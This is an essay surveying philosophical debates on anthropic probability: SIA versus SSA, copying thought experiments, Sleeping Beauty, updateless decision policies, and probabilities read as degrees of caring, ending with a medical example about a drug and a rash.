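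Full non-indexical conditioning avoids probabilities about who you are, but its evidence doesn't behave like ordinary evidence. The possible results of an ordinary observation exclude each other, so they can't all raise your credence in the same hypothesis. But "someone saw 0" and "someone saw 1" can both be true if there are many copies. Each is more likely with many copies than with one, so either finding raises your credence that there are many.

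In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argues that the rival methods do no better. Suppose a machine duplicates you immediately if a coin lands tails, but a minute later if it lands heads. Under SIA, you should favor tails by 2 to 1 during that minute and then return to even odds, a change you could have predicted. Now suppose the machine instead creates one person after heads and ten after tails, and you know you are the last person created. Under SSA, the odds are 10 to 1 on heads, because you were certain to be last after heads but had only a 1/10 chance after tails. You then find a lever that creates nine more copies if the coin landed heads and otherwise does nothing. Pulling it would bring the odds down to even, although the coin has already landed. Armstrong concludes from such results that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept.

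A commenter defends SIA by saying that the copied person has lost information. During the minute, she knows that she exists. Afterward, she can't tell whether she existed a minute ago or has just come into being with someone else's memories, so her credences should be expected to change. This seems right about the delayed copying, but it doesn't apply to the random bits, because all those copies existed from the start and have only gained information.

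### What will a copied person remember?

In another LessWrong discussion, someone argued that there must be a fact that a theory of anthropic probability can get right or wrong, because if you take part in many copying experiments, you will end up remembering some frequency of outcomes. You might remember waking as the first copy half the time, or much less often, and the frequency might depend on the thickness of the computer chips that run the copies. A theory that covers only how to choose doesn't predict this frequency.

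The reply was that different copies remember different frequencies. An observer outside the experiment can list every copy and what it remembers, and this list doesn't seem to leave out any facts. The original arguer objected that, on the many-worlds view, ordinary coin tosses also split observers, and some of them remember only heads. Yet we remember about half heads, and we had good reason to expect that.

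Azhar and colleagues describe a thought experiment that makes the disagreement more exact. Researchers replace a person with five clones, numbered in order of creation, then replace each clone with five more, and so on for 100 rounds. In every round, each clone bets on his number, winning $10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Of the 5¹⁰⁰ clones at the end, 99.77% have guessed correctly at least 10 times and so made money. The researchers also give each group of clones a second set of numbers, chosen by a random process, and the same percentage make money betting on these. Unless told, the clones couldn't work out which of their two lists came from the random process, even by pooling all their records.

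This is a strong challenge to the claim that only a random draw can justify a probability. Someone who denies that the creation numbers have probabilities has to say that a clone can confidently expect to profit from one list but not from the other. They can still recommend the same bets on both lists, because betting makes money on average either way. But they can't move from "99.77% of the clones will remember making money" to "I will very probably remember making money". The first claim follows from the design of the experiment, but inferring the second from it requires some principle of indifference among the clones.

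Wei Dai suggested that remembered frequencies might not matter for choice. In each round of his example, researchers make two copies, B and C, of a man labeled A. All three guess whether they are A, and then learn the answer. The researchers make an extra copy of each man and give that copy a cake if the man guessed correctly. They then delete everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. The survivor remembers having been A every time, but all three should still guess "not A", because their copies then get two cakes per round instead of one. Someone objected that deleting people to change the frequency is cheating, and that a third of the people who learn their label learn that they are A. Both frequencies correctly describe the experiment, and neither side had a rule for choosing between them.

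Copies in the same world can have identical records. Suppose the researchers toss a fair coin 1,000 times, double the number of copies after every tails, and show every copy the full list of results at the end. In nearly every possible world, the list contains about 500 tails, and the subject can predict this before the first toss from world probabilities alone. A thirder would also expect about 500 tails before the experiment, but once she has been through the copying and hasn't yet seen the list, she would expect about 667, because worlds with more tails contain many more copies.

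The probabilities that go into a policy are also enough to predict, in advance, anything that all the copies in a world will see, but not anything that differs from copy to copy, such as their door numbers.

### Updating for its own sake

Someone who chooses by policy can have any self-locating credences. DiGiovanni agrees in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, but denies that this makes updating pointless, or that people who act on updated credences are irrational to update because they lose by doing so.

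Briggs gives a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, so even by EDT she should commit to refusing the combination of bets. If she can't or doesn't, she has to decide when she wakes, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should then decide as if it were still Sunday. The two bets together lose money, but that doesn't make it a mistake to accept the second one, given what she now believes.

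One could object that a belief an agent has committed to ignoring isn't really a belief. DiGiovanni answers that EDT compares only available actions, and a commitment makes some actions unavailable. The agent uses her updated credences whenever she has a real choice. Someone who holds as a basic principle that every decision should be ex ante optimal will still disagree. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute that principle, but the Dutch book argument relies on it and so can't establish it.

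The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that there is no particular reason to have beliefs except to set betting odds. He lets considerations such as simplicity guide one's initial credences, but not the choice of a rule for updating them. DiGiovanni sees no principled reason to treat the two differently. If the right way to update depended on the right theory of choice, a person torn between CDT and EDT would have to adjust her beliefs about the world to match her uncertainty about how to act. She would also have to update differently if she became more altruistic, though we don't normally let our values decide questions of fact.

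The defense also needs a reason, independent of betting, to prefer one way of updating to another. DiGiovanni breaks the question into how likely you were to exist in a given world and what fraction of the observers there have your evidence. Multiplying the two gives SSA with the widest reference class if you were certain to exist in any world that could contain you, and SIA if your chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers. DiGiovanni admits that the probability of one's own existence is a strange quantity.

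Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, derives the thirder's answer from Lewis's own Principal Principle, the principle that one's credence in an event should usually equal its known chance. Thomas applies this to anyone whose evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world. For Beauty, "this is the Monday awakening" and "this is the last awakening" both do this. Given either, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The first condition makes heads and Monday as likely as tails and Monday, and the second makes heads and Monday as likely as tails and Tuesday, so her credence in each of the three should be 1/3. Unlike Elga, Thomas doesn't need a separate principle of indifference. A follower of Lewis would deny that her credence should be 1/2 under either condition, and someone who thinks no fact picks out today would reject both conditions. But the argument is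 about how chance should guide belief and doesn't depend on Beauty being offered a bet.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, accepts that SIA can lead people to depart from policies they would have wanted to commit to. He suggests that anyone who worries about this should act updatelessly without giving up epistemology. Carl Shulman compared this to being a Democrat who opposes every position the Democrats hold. Carlsmith replied that people who aren't altruistic or updateless can still ask whether the Doomsday argument is sound or whether the universe is infinite, and that they want an answer about the world. He seems right about that, but the answer has no practical use for an agent who always follows the best policy.

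### Probabilities as degrees of caring

A policy calculation still uses the odds of whole worlds, and Dai doubts that these are ordinary beliefs, although they look like them. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considers three views. If only one possible world is real, probabilities could be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, probabilities could be beliefs about which one we are in, or they could measure how real each one is. The problem he sees with all three views is that they need starting probabilities from before anyone has observed anything. Those should express complete ignorance, yet any particular choice of numbers seems to contain information that has no source.

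He leans toward the view that all possible worlds are real and that a probability expresses how much one cares about a world. Decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, so it gives the same recommendations if both numbers represent values. The starting probabilities can then be arbitrary, because people's values can be arbitrary. On this view, Beauty gives heads and tails 1/2 each because she cares equally about what happens in both.

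Commenters asked why anyone should then care about worlds that go badly, since a person could care only about worlds in which money appears in her bank account whenever she wishes for it, and be perfectly rational. Dai replied that hardly anyone cares that way. He asked whether his critic would spend all his money on lottery tickets if he learned that every possible world is real. If not, the critic already cares more about worlds that follow simple laws.

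The critic thought this a good point but still felt there was a question about what he would actually experience. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and it had failed. Dai's proposal explains why someone with normal concerns wouldn't plan around wishes, but not why the critic was right to expect failure, which he would have seen whatever he cared about. If Dai's proposal is correct, that expectation was not a belief that could be true or false. A policy could then do everything that probabilities do, but we would have to give up prediction as most people understand it.

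### What a rash shows about a theory

We can separate these uses of probability with a medical story from Azhar and colleagues' paper. According to theory A, the world contains 100 million people without a certain gene and 100 billion with it. According to theory B, it contains only the 100 million without it. Nobody can test for the gene or count the population. A disease causes a painful rash that lasts two weeks. A new drug prevents the rash in people with the gene but makes it last a month in everyone else.

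Suppose the theories start out equally likely, everyone catches the disease, and the drug either prevents or adds about two weeks of pain. A doctor who wants to minimize total suffering should prescribe it as long as theory A has a probability above 1/1000, because so many more people would benefit if A is true. If she wants to minimize average suffering, she should prescribe it only if that probability exceeds a threshold slightly above 1/2, so at even odds she narrowly decides against it. In either case, she can choose a policy without asking how likely any patient is to have the gene.

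A patient who takes the drug will want to know how likely a month of pain is, but the doctor's calculation doesn't include that probability. Azhar and colleagues leave the two theories at even odds, so their rule makes it about 50%. Under SIA, theory A is already 1,001 times more likely than theory B before anyone takes the drug, and the probability of a month of pain is about 0.2%.

The rash then lasts a month. For Azhar and colleagues, this evidence lowers the probability of theory A to about 0.1%, because the result was certain on theory B but had only a 1 in 1,001 chance on theory A. Under SIA, the same evidence only cancels theory A's earlier advantage, returning the odds to even. Someone who chooses by policy can still decide how to bet on the theories after such a rash. Both theories imply that 100 million people would be making that bet, so she bets at even odds if she adds up everyone's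 winnings, and at 1,001 to 1 against theory A if she averages them over the population. The right bet therefore depends on her values, even though they have no bearing on whether another 100 billion people exist.
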